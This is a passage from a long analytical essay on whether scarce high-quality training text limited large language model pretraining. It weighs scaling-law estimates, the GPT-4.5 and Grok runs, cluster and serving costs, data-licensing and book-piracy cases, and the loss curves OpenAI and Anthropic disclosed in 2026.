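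In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov argues that loss has always fallen slowly with compute, so labs need enormous increases to get an impressive model. No model after GPT-4 had taken another full hundredfold step, and the largest had 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, about half a step on a logarithmic scale. He says that scaling laws could be ending only if text were running out, but that models trained on 2024 hardware "should still have more than enough". He expects trouble with text only for later hardware.

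These positions are mostly compatible. Researchers measure a scaling law on held-out text of the same kind as the training text. If a lab adds worse and worse pages, its model can keep getting better at predicting such pages at the rate the law implies, while learning less that is useful. Ord's claim about practical value can therefore be true even if the scaling law holds.

Ord's claim also has a weakness, because a disappointing tenfold increase is evidence of poor text only if the same increase with good text would have done better. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord said that halving a model's error takes about a million times as much compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by only about 11 per cent. When the host suggested that the companies had "soaked up all of the good books", Ord agreed but added that the explanation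 was "somewhat disputed".

### The Orion reports

Much of the evidence that good text had become scarce comes from November 2024 reports in The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters about Orion, then OpenAI's next large model. The reports relied largely on unnamed employees, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or what they had seen.

According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI employees blamed the difficulty of finding good web pages the company had not already used. They said OpenAI had also trained Orion on synthetic text, which made Orion too much like earlier models. Google's employees described disappointing results for the next Gemini despite more data and compute, and Anthropic's said the same of Claude 3.5 Opus.

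SemiAnalysis gave a different account of the Anthropic model, saying that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected and that Anthropic kept it private to use it for improving the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI found both accounts believable, but reasoned that a dramatically better model would have been worth releasing even at a high price.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). At the launch, Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) listed "dwindling availability of good data" among the problems facing pretraining, along with cost and diminishing returns.

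The size of the improvement can be explained without reference to data. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of what OpenAI should have expected with text of constant quality. The table applies the formula to GPT-3 at its published size, GPT-4 at its leaked size, and a hypothetical successor with ten times GPT-4's FLOP and the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Improvement on the previous model |
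|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3T | 0.191 | |
| GPT-4 | 280 billion | 13T | 0.084 | 0.108 |
| Successor with ten times the FLOP | 890 billion | 41T | 0.056 | 0.028 |

The successor's calculated improvement is about a quarter of GPT-4's, even though the calculation doesn't assume the new text is worse. GPT-4's is larger because it followed a model trained on far too little text for its size, and because its compute increased much more. The ratio is only approximate, because the formula ignores the difference between dense and sparse models and users don't experience loss directly. Still, a "far smaller" improvement is roughly what the formula would have predicted.

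GPT-4.5's results also show little sign of damage from worse text. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated earlier trends to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and found that GPT-4.5 was on track or slightly ahead. The text could still have been worse, because better training methods could have hidden the damage.

The Orion explanation also has a timing problem. By November 2024 Anthropic had already released Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI had released GPT-4o and Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B. Disappointment with Orion could not have kept those runs small, though it could have affected runs that labs planned in 2025.

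### What people at the labs said openly

Public statements from the labs became more pessimistic over time, though not uniformly.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that on a naive view the field was not far from running out of data. His guess was that this would "not be a blocker", because there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, but he declined to give details. In late 2024, after the Orion reports, he said that Anthropic saw no evidence of progress levelling off, though it could stop at any time.

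Ilya Sutskever changed his mind more publicly. In November 2024, Reuters paraphrased him as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His quoted words were vaguer. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said that it now mattered more to scale the right thing. A month later, he said at NeurIPS that there is only one internet. He had left OpenAI in May 2024 to run Safe Superintelligence, a startup with far less money for large runs, so he had a commercial reason to say that size was no longer decisive. But he also knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI had chosen its text.

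The most useful statement comes from *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a conversation between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the people who trained the model, which OpenAI published in April 2025. One team member said that OpenAI had been largely short of compute up to and including GPT-4, but that starting with GPT-4.5 it was "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* also quotes the team as saying it was "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce".

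This is direct testimony from people who had seen the data, and it supports Ord. But they described a shortage in only "some aspects" of the data, and nobody in the conversation listed them. The team also described a run that strained OpenAI's hardware. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said they needed more compute than any single cluster could supply, so they had to spread the training over several. When the conversation turned to the next tenfold increase, he said he would most want fault tolerance, the ability to keep going when chips and network links fail.

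Being limited by data evidently did not stop OpenAI from attempting a run that it described as a tenfold increase. The team expected to respond with research on learning more from each token, and spoke of combining gains of 10 or 20 per cent. They said that such research had received little attention while compute was scarcer than data. If so, the public methods for making the most of scarce text, which Nesov used to forecast a shortage, may be well short of the best possible.

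### What labs did to get better text

Some labs paid large sums for access to certain kinds of text. Epoch AI lists agreements between OpenAI and Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported that Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The payments cover more than pretraining text. News deals usually let a chatbot display current articles, and they also reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

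Other text came without permission. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and used the transcripts to train GPT-4. In Bartz v. Anthropic, another case brought by authors, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, at least five million of them from LibGen. Anthropic later bought printed books, often second-hand, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It spent many millions of dollars on this and hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world".

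Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Because the settlement was compensation for piracy, $3,000 is far more than a lab would pay to train on a book.

The volumes are small next to a training set. The table assumes 9,000 spoken words an hour and 80,000 words a book.

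| Source | Volume | Approximate tokens | Share of a 15T dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's YouTube transcripts | 1 million hours | 0.01T | under 0.1 per cent |
| Anthropic's pirated books | 7 million copies | 0.7T | 5 per cent |
| All books, by Google's 2010 count | 130 million titles | 13T | 87 per cent |

OpenAI probably transcribed YouTube to get conversation, which is rare in written text. It can't have been filling a shortage of tokens, because a million hours of speech contains less than a thousandth of the tokens that GPT-4 reportedly processed. Meta's case is similar. If its copy of LibGen was about as large as Anthropic's, it held around 0.5T tokens, or 3 per cent of Llama 3's 15.6T. By the square-root rule, losing LibGen would have made the largest run that Meta's text could support only about 6 per cent smaller. Meta's document concerned benchmark scores, which a lab wants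 to raise whatever the size of the run.

If DeepSeek's finding holds, better text can even reduce the number of tokens a run needs. A lab's willingness to pay for books is then evidence that good text was valuable and hard to get, but not that a shortage of it made the lab's runs smaller.

The last row of the table also counts against the idea that labs had trained on all books. They had trained on those already digitised. Most of the rest sat in libraries, and many were in languages other than English. If buying and scanning each copy cost $20, a trillion tokens of books would cost $200 million, a large but plausible expense for a company whose training runs cost hundreds of millions. Copyright may have been a greater obstacle than cost. Epoch AI expected legal restrictions to have little effect on the total volume of text, but thought they could affect books and respected news outlets most.

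### How much is the next trillion tokens worth?

A lab could settle much of this argument by measuring how much less a model learns from each extra trillion tokens, but this is difficult to measure.

A model's loss depends on the text used to test it. The GPT-4.5 team said that researchers mostly judge a model by how well it compresses held-out text they think is good. If that text is too similar to the training data, the test rewards memorisation. The team prefers to test on OpenAI's internal code, which they know is not on the internet. Training on another trillion tokens of novels or medical papers might make a model more valuable but hardly change its loss on that code. Benchmarks have the opposite bias, since a lab can raise its exam scores by changing the mix of training text, as Alibaba probably did with Qwen2.5-72B.

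A lab planning a larger run wants to know what happens when it adds worse pages to the good ones it already has. Li and colleagues held the number of tokens fixed, so they measured what happens when worse pages replace better ones. Alibaba did test adding pages, by loosening its filters for Qwen2, but the experiment could not distinguish mediocre text from useless text. Mohri and colleagues found that the answer also changes with scale.

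Even without a measurement, we can work out how bad the extra text would have to be to matter. Suppose a lab has 15T good tokens and wants a dense run of 3×10^26 FLOP, which needs 45T tokens at Meta's ratio, so it adds 30T tokens of worse text. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula and counts each worse token as a fraction of a good one.

| Value of a worse token, relative to a good one | Extra loss | Equivalent loss of compute | Equivalent run with good text |
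|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0015 | 14 per cent | 2.6×10^26 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 0.0034 | 30 per cent | 2.1×10^26 FLOP |
| 0.25 | 0.0061 | 46 per cent | 1.6×10^26 FLOP |
| 0 | 0.0105 | 64 per cent | 1.1×10^26 FLOP |

Even if the extra text taught the model nothing, the run would match one that used only good text and was five times the size of GPT-4's. But the lab would waste two thirds of its chips, and if it had foreseen this, it would have used them for something else. If the extra text taught the model half as much as good text, the waste would be smaller but still serious, and a lab might well go ahead.

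A lab can repeat its good text instead of training on text that is nearly worthless, so it should add new pages only where they help more than another pass over the good text would. A shortage of good text therefore can't waste more compute than repetition would, which for this run is probably no more than about 30 per cent of the total.

This reply to Ord works if "good text" means the best few per cent of the web, since labs had at least 15T tokens of that. The reply is much weaker if "good text" means books. Suppose a lab wanted books to make up a quarter of the 45T tokens and had only Anthropic's seven million copies. It would have to train on each book about 16 times, and the last few passes would be worth less than half as much as fresh text. The lab would probably use a smaller share of books, and its model would learn relatively more from ordinary web pages than GPT-4 did.

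## What else held run size down?

A lab might have kept its runs small even with all the good text it could use. It might have lacked chips, doubted that customers would pay for a bigger model, or found a better use for the compute. If any one of these alone would have kept runs to the same size, a shortage of text explains little about the limit.

### Clusters

The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so a lab normally gathers them in a single cluster with very fast connections. Patel and Nishball (2024), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that models had stayed near GPT-4's level only because hardware limits had kept anyone from putting much more compute into a single model.

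Chip speed limits the size of a run. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 can do about 3×10^14 FLOP per second and an H100 about 10^15, and labs typically get about 40 per cent of that in training. The table gives the largest run that each cluster could finish in four months.

| Cluster | When | Largest run (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 A100s | 2022, used for GPT-4 | 3×10^25 | 1.4 |
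| 30,000 H100s | late 2023 | 1.2×10^26 | 6 |
| 100,000 H100s | 2024 | 4×10^26 | 20 |
| 200,000 H100s and H200s | early 2025, xAI's Colossus | 8×10^26 | 40 |

Nesov estimated in *What o3 Becomes by 2028* that no training cluster before 2024 had more than about 30,000 H100s. Labs usually release a model some months after training it, so nearly all the models released in 2023 and 2024 were trained on clusters that allowed at most about six times GPT-4's FLOP. This explains why nobody released a model trained with twenty times GPT-4's FLOP in those years, but not why most leading models used less than three times. Meta's 16,384 H100s could have done 6.8×10^25 FLOP in four months, but its largest Llama 3 run used 3.8×10^25.

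Across the industry, the slack looks even larger. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the fastest company-owned clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. That figure overstates the slack at any one lab, because the owner of the fastest cluster was not always the developer of the largest model. Pilz and colleagues also counted each chip at its fastest precision, which is 8-bit for an H100, so the ratio would be nearer five for a lab training in 16-bit. They also left out the computing used for experiments before a run. Still, they found no significant change in the ratio between 2019 and 2025, and a sudden shortage of chips should have reduced it.

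Clusters of 100,000 H100s were hard to build and run. Each cost about $5 billion and needed 150 megawatts. According to Patel and Nishball, no single data-centre building had that much power available for a new cluster, so xAI converted an old factory in Memphis. Larger clusters also fail more often. Even if each chip's network link failed only once in five years, a new cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure after about 26 minutes.

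A run of 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times GPT-4's, was out of reach. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that it would have taken three months on at least 200,000, and probably about half, of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips for its users and its experiments. But 10^26 FLOP was within reach of several labs by the end of 2024, and the limit has since risen much further. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 Microsoft's largest data centre could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. Yet Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

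### The price of a large model

Few customers would pay so much more for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, given how the two compared. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which were 30 and 15 times its GPT-4o prices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API leaving developers in limbo*. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on the kind of question, according to *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025).

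OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. According to a TechCrunch report republished by Ammon News, the company announced less than two months later that developers would lose access on 14 July 2025. It recommended GPT-4.1 instead, which it described as similar or better in key areas at a much lower cost.

Labs moved to smaller models after GPT-4. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates model sizes from prices and speeds, since a bigger model takes more computation per token and answers more slowly. It puts GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters, though that could easily be off by a factor of two, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. One of Erdil's main explanations is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in far more users than the labs had expected, which made the cost of each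 answer matter more.

Memory was another obstacle to larger runs. To write each token, chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and an H100 takes about 20 milliseconds to read its entire memory. If a model is too big for one server, each token must pass through several in turn, which takes longer. At about 80 tokens a second, Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a maximum model size of about 1.3 trillion parameters on 2023 servers, 1.1 trillion on 2024 servers, and 27 trillion on the much larger units that Nvidia began selling in 2025. A sparse model with one parameter in eight active, trained with 10^26 FLOP at 120 tokens per active parameter, would have about 3 trillion parameters in total. Before 2025, a lab could have trained such a model but not run it at 80 tokens a second.

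Even if serving costs limit a model's parameters, a lab can use more FLOP by training the model on more text. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters and used them all for every token, Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP implies about 32T training tokens. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same model would need 83T, and more if the model is sparse, because it would use fewer parameters per token. No developer has reported training a model of this period on that many tokens, so a lab that insisted on a small model could have run out of new text.

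A lab that ruled out a bigger model because of serving costs would have had little reason to keep adding tokens, even with unlimited text. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 40T to 80T tokens lowers the loss of a 200-billion-parameter model by 0.005. Doubling its parameters instead takes the same extra FLOP and lowers the loss by 0.012. Serving costs could therefore have kept most runs of 2024 near their actual size without any shortage of text.

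One objection is that a lab can train a giant model, never sell it, and use it to teach a small one, a technique called distillation. Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei denying it for Sonnet. A lab would train a giant model for this purpose only if the small model improved enough to repay the cost.

### Better uses for the chips

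In late 2024, labs found a much cheaper way to improve their models. In reasoning training, a model practises on difficult problems, and reinforcement learning rewards it for correct solutions. Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5 gives the example of a lab that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the lab could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

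Other figures from the time also suggest that reinforcement learning brought very high returns. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, cost about $1 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. OpenAI released o3 only four months after the full version of o1, with ten times as much reasoning training and much better results. Amodei wrote in January 2025, "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". A lab that could spend its next hundred million dollars on reinforcement learning would not have put it into pretraining, however much text it had.

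OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had no time. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI trained a smaller model as far as its methods allowed and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI could not tell how much the cost of serving a larger model mattered. It also thinks OpenAI lacked some of the data needed to take post-training further, a shortage that more web pages would not have relieved.

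Reasoning cannot explain the runs behind Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4o, which labs planned before these results. Those runs competed for chips with experiments and users. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and another $1.8 billion on running its models, according to an Epoch AI breakdown based on documents for investors. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6 per cent of the research and development money went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final runs' share would be larger if measured in FLOP, because chips are idle more often during experiments.

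Money was therefore not the limit. At $2 per H100-hour, half of OpenAI's research and development budget would have paid for about 1.8×10^27 FLOP, more than eighty times GPT-4's run. A run that size would have needed over 400,000 H100s for four months, more than any cluster had, but OpenAI could have afforded one several times the size of GPT-4o's. It evidently expected more from experiments, through which a lab learns how to get a better model from the same FLOP. It is impossible to tell from the budget whether better text would have changed that judgement.

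### The runs that did grow

Two companies went well beyond GPT-4's size in 2024. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as a tenfold jump over GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent of top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4. This range fits OpenAI's description much better than Epoch AI's other estimate of 6.4×10^25 FLOP, which is only three times GPT-4.

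xAI's Grok-3, released the same month, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP, at 22 times GPT-4. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, after about 246 million H100-hours of training at a cost of $490 million, according to Epoch AI, though that estimate relies on vague public statements from xAI. At the launch, xAI put Grok 4's pretraining on a par with Grok 3's, so the additional compute went mostly to reinforcement learning.

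A run of 3×10^26 FLOP needs at least 32T tokens. Neither company has published where it got them or how often it repeated them, but evidently a lab could find enough text to go ahead. xAI had existed for less than two years when it released Grok-3, and if a newcomer could assemble the text for such a run, a shortage of text is unlikely to have stopped Google or Anthropic from attempting one. The OpenAI team called itself "data bound" in some respects, but its bigger problem at the start was speed. According to Lockwood's notes on the team's discussion, the estimated time to finish was at one point two years, before engineers fixed a few faults in the system.

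### Poor text, poor timing or normal returns

Text could still have held back pretraining if these runs gave such poor results that other labs decided not to follow. Sam Altman warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", according to Fortune, and OpenAI published these scores at the launch:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, a small reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
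| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin on factual questions, which depend most on a model's training text. Even o1 answered only 47 per cent of those questions correctly. Such a large gain would be surprising if most of the additional text had been worthless, but it is not conclusive evidence that the text helped, because a bigger model also retains more of the same text.

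GPT-4.5's coding results fit better with poor data as the explanation. Willison reports in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that the model scored 45 per cent on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark, below DeepSeek-V3's 48 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60. If GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's FLOP, DeepSeek matched it with about a sixtieth of the compute. OpenAI may have had too little good code for a model of that size, or DeepSeek and Anthropic may have had better post-training for programming. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

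GPT-4.5 falls on or slightly above the earlier trend in tmychow's measurements, which suggests normal returns to compute. That trend came from the eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve, and most of the difference between them should come from compute. Better post-training may still account for part of GPT-4.5's gain.

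GPT-4.5 disappointed mostly because of its timing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably began training it in May 2024 and finished in September, the month it first released o1. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, customers compared it with reasoning models, and o3-mini beat it in mathematics, science and coding at roughly a fiftieth of the price. They had also seen two years of improvements to GPT-4, so the gain over the latest version looked small. According to Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, whom Axios quoted, o1's advantage on most problems showed that pretraining was not the best use of compute that year. He was comparing two uses of the same chips, and o1 would still have come out ahead if GPT-4.5's training text had been excellent.

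Grok 4 is weaker evidence on whether scarce text limited pretraining, because most of xAI's added compute went to reinforcement learning. Reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer, and some suspected that xAI lacked the better training methods its competitors had found through experiments. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that the company had "kind of tried to brute force" its way to a result. If so, a lab with better methods would have got more out of the same text and chips.

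## Was text about to run short after 2025, and has it?

Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 were trained on clusters of about 100,000 H100 chips. Labs were planning systems about ten times as powerful for 2026, and even people who thought there was enough text for the 2024 runs doubted there would be enough for runs on these systems. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that allow a first test of these doubts.

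### Two ways to date the shortage

Epoch AI's median date of 2028 comes from extending past growth. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15T tokens in mid-2024, and Villalobos and colleagues had found that training sets were growing about 2.4 times a year. At that pace, the largest set would reach their effective stock of 300T tokens around the end of 2027. But at least half of that stock comes from counting repeated use of the same text. The largest set would pass the 100T or so tokens of distinct usable text on the indexed web in the autumn of 2026. After that, a lab could keep to the trend only by repeating text or going beyond the public web.

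Both dates come later if growth is slower. The largest known token count grew by a factor of only about 1.7 a year between GPT-4 and Llama 4 Scout, which reached 40T in April 2025. At that rate, it would pass 100T at the start of 2027 and 300T at the start of 2029.

Nesov started from hardware instead. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI's site in Abilene would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, with a combined speed of about 1.1×10^21 FLOP per second. In three and a half months at 40 per cent of that speed, they could complete a training run of about 4×10^27 FLOP. For 2028, Nesov assumed a system costing $140 billion, which could complete a run of about 5×10^28 FLOP.

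The formula for the number of tokens, D = √(rC/6), then gives the demand for text. For a very sparse model, with one parameter in 32 active, Nesov took r to be 240 tokens per active parameter:

√(240 × 4×10^27 ÷ 6) = 4×10^14, or 400T tokens

The same ratio gives about 1,400T for the 2028 run. The table shows how much these figures depend on the ratio.

| Size of run (FLOP) | r = 40 | r = 60 | r = 120 | r = 240 |
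|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^27 | 160T | 200T | 280T | 400T |
| 5×10^28 | 580T | 710T | 1,000T | 1,400T |

Even the smallest figure for 2026 is more than the distinct usable text on the indexed web, so a run of 4×10^27 FLOP would have to repeat text at any of these ratios. The number of passes depends on the ratio: a lab with 40T tokens would need four at 40 tokens per parameter and ten at 240. Four passes is close to what researchers have tested. By the effective-data formula, four passes through 40T tokens are equivalent to about 150T tokens of fresh text, and ten passes to about 310T.

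The ratio of 240 training tokens per active parameter makes the shortage look more severe than any other assumption does, and it is also the hardest to defend. A model trained on 400T tokens at that ratio would have about 1.7 trillion active parameters and, with one in 32 active, 53 trillion in total. That is about twice the 27 trillion that Nesov elsewhere says is the most Nvidia's 2025 servers can run at a reasonable speed. A lab would probably choose a less sparse model. With one parameter in eight active, the model would have about 19 trillion parameters and need 280T tokens.

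Nesov didn't treat 400T as a hard limit. The essay suggests a lab could repeat a dataset like Qwen3's or Llama 4 Scout's five times to reach up to 200T tokens, or repeat 46T tokens six times for the less sparse model. The 2028 run would be much harder to supply. It would need something like 100T tokens repeated 14 times, and Nesov thought a lab would sooner use the compute for something else, such as training on video.

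A commenter on the essay doubted that video would help much with current methods, because predicting a frame is far harder than predicting a token. A text model chooses among perhaps 65,000 tokens, while the number of possible frames is vastly larger.

On Nesov's figures, demand for text would also grow more slowly after about 2029, when spending on training systems could no longer keep growing. Compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, down from 3.55. Since the text a run needs grows with the square root of its compute, demand for text would grow by a factor of about 1.2 a year instead of 1.9.

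### OpenAI's loss curve

If text had begun to run out, the loss of new models should have fallen more slowly or stopped falling. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss (log-perplexity) of the company's base models, which are models before post-training, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's newest, unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which means perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year and then by about 14 per cent a year.

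The size of the change depends on how the lines are drawn. METR now puts it at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 was the exception in the flat period, scoring about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. It was the only OpenAI model of that period to come from a far larger run, so its lower loss is consistent with the scaling laws.

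The chart may not measure this accurately. OpenAI acknowledges that the code sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed the software that splits text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for that. If the new software puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and later models look worse than they are. This could explain part of the flat stretch but not the fall in 2026, which came two years after the change.

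Another problem is that the test contains only code, so a lab can improve its score by adding code to the training mix without getting much better at predicting ordinary prose. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites choosing how much code to use as an example of the unglamorous work behind recent gains. He would also like the chart to have training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

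The steep part of the curve is too steep to come only from larger runs on more text. Loss falls there at 0.156 a year for nine months, or about 0.12 in total. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a run like GPT-4's ends only 0.084 above the lowest possible loss, so even unlimited compute and text could not produce that fall. The comparison is rough because the formula describes general text and a fixed training method, but it suggests that OpenAI found better methods, better text for predicting code, or both.

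### Why the loss started falling faster

One explanation of the break has little to do with text. gw (*gw's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI could then apply that research together, and use chips it had been unable to use well, in several larger runs over the following months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

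METR has since proposed a hypothesis for why two indexes that combine many benchmarks, one from Epoch AI and one of its own, show no sudden improvement in early 2026 to match the fall in loss. In a research note summarised by Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer. Models could have become better at this in 2024 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed. Benchmark scores would then have risen steadily, first because of reasoning and later because of pretraining.

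Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, partly in response to OpenAI's. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and, on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, scored well above the strongest Claude model then on sale, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心.

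METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies tested on different text, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Both companies could draw on the same web, so a shortage of public text should have flattened both curves at about the same time. OpenAI's flat stretch therefore probably had a cause specific to OpenAI.

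The timing of the improvement is also evidence that public text was not the main limit before 2026. The web did not suddenly grow that year, and FineWeb has been growing by only about 10 per cent a year. If scarce text kept the loss high until February 2026, OpenAI must then have found a way to get much more out of nearly the same web, or found text elsewhere. That is possible, since synthetic data improved over the same period, but it would mean that a shortage slowed progress without stopping it.

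### How large the runs of 2026 were

Anthropic's other disclosure bears more directly on the demand for text. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report, these included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, the figures include reinforcement learning, so the pretraining runs were smaller still.

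A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 26T tokens for a dense model at Meta's ratio, and 45T to 63T for a sparse one at the ratios that Nesov used in 2025. The indexed web has roughly 100T tokens of distinct usable text, which is enough for either, though a lab would have to collect much of it. Nesov calculated that a run on 2026 hardware would need 400T tokens, or 6 to 15 times as many. That forecast was too high for these models mainly because the runs were at least 40 times smaller than the hardware allowed, which alone cuts the demand for text by a factor of more than six.

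Nesov replied to backslashN with new guesses. The old ones relied on Anthropic's prices for its Opus models and on assumptions about how efficiently its chips run them. To fit the lower FLOP count, Nesov now supposes that the Opus 4 models are smaller and were trained on fewer tokens per active parameter. The token counts in the table follow from these guesses.

| | Nesov's earlier guess | Guess after the disclosure |
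|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, Opus 4 models | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Tokens for one such model | 78T | 27T |
| FLOP for one such model | 3×10^26 | 7×10^25 |
| FLOP for a leading model of 2027 | 6×10^27 | 1.5×10^27 |
| Tokens for the 2027 model | 350T | 120T |

The estimated demand for text falls by almost two thirds in both cases. The Apple study's factor of three gives the new ratio if the best ratio for a dense model is Chinchilla's 20 rather than Meta's 40. But Nesov chose the new ratio to make prices, model sizes and FLOP consistent with each other, not by measuring the best ratio.

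Some models may be much larger than these. Nesov points out that "most of the Claude models" allows for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. If Fable took 3×10^26 FLOP, which Nesov considers possible, it would have needed 55T tokens at 60 tokens per active parameter or 77T at 120. A lab could still get that many tokens from the indexed web, but only by using most of the text worth using or by training twice on a smaller collection. The 2027 run in the last row would need more tokens than the whole indexed web contains, so it would involve some repetition, synthetic text or private sources.

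Other labs may also use more FLOP than Anthropic. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, so the 10^26 figure may not be typical.

### Overtraining and continued pretraining

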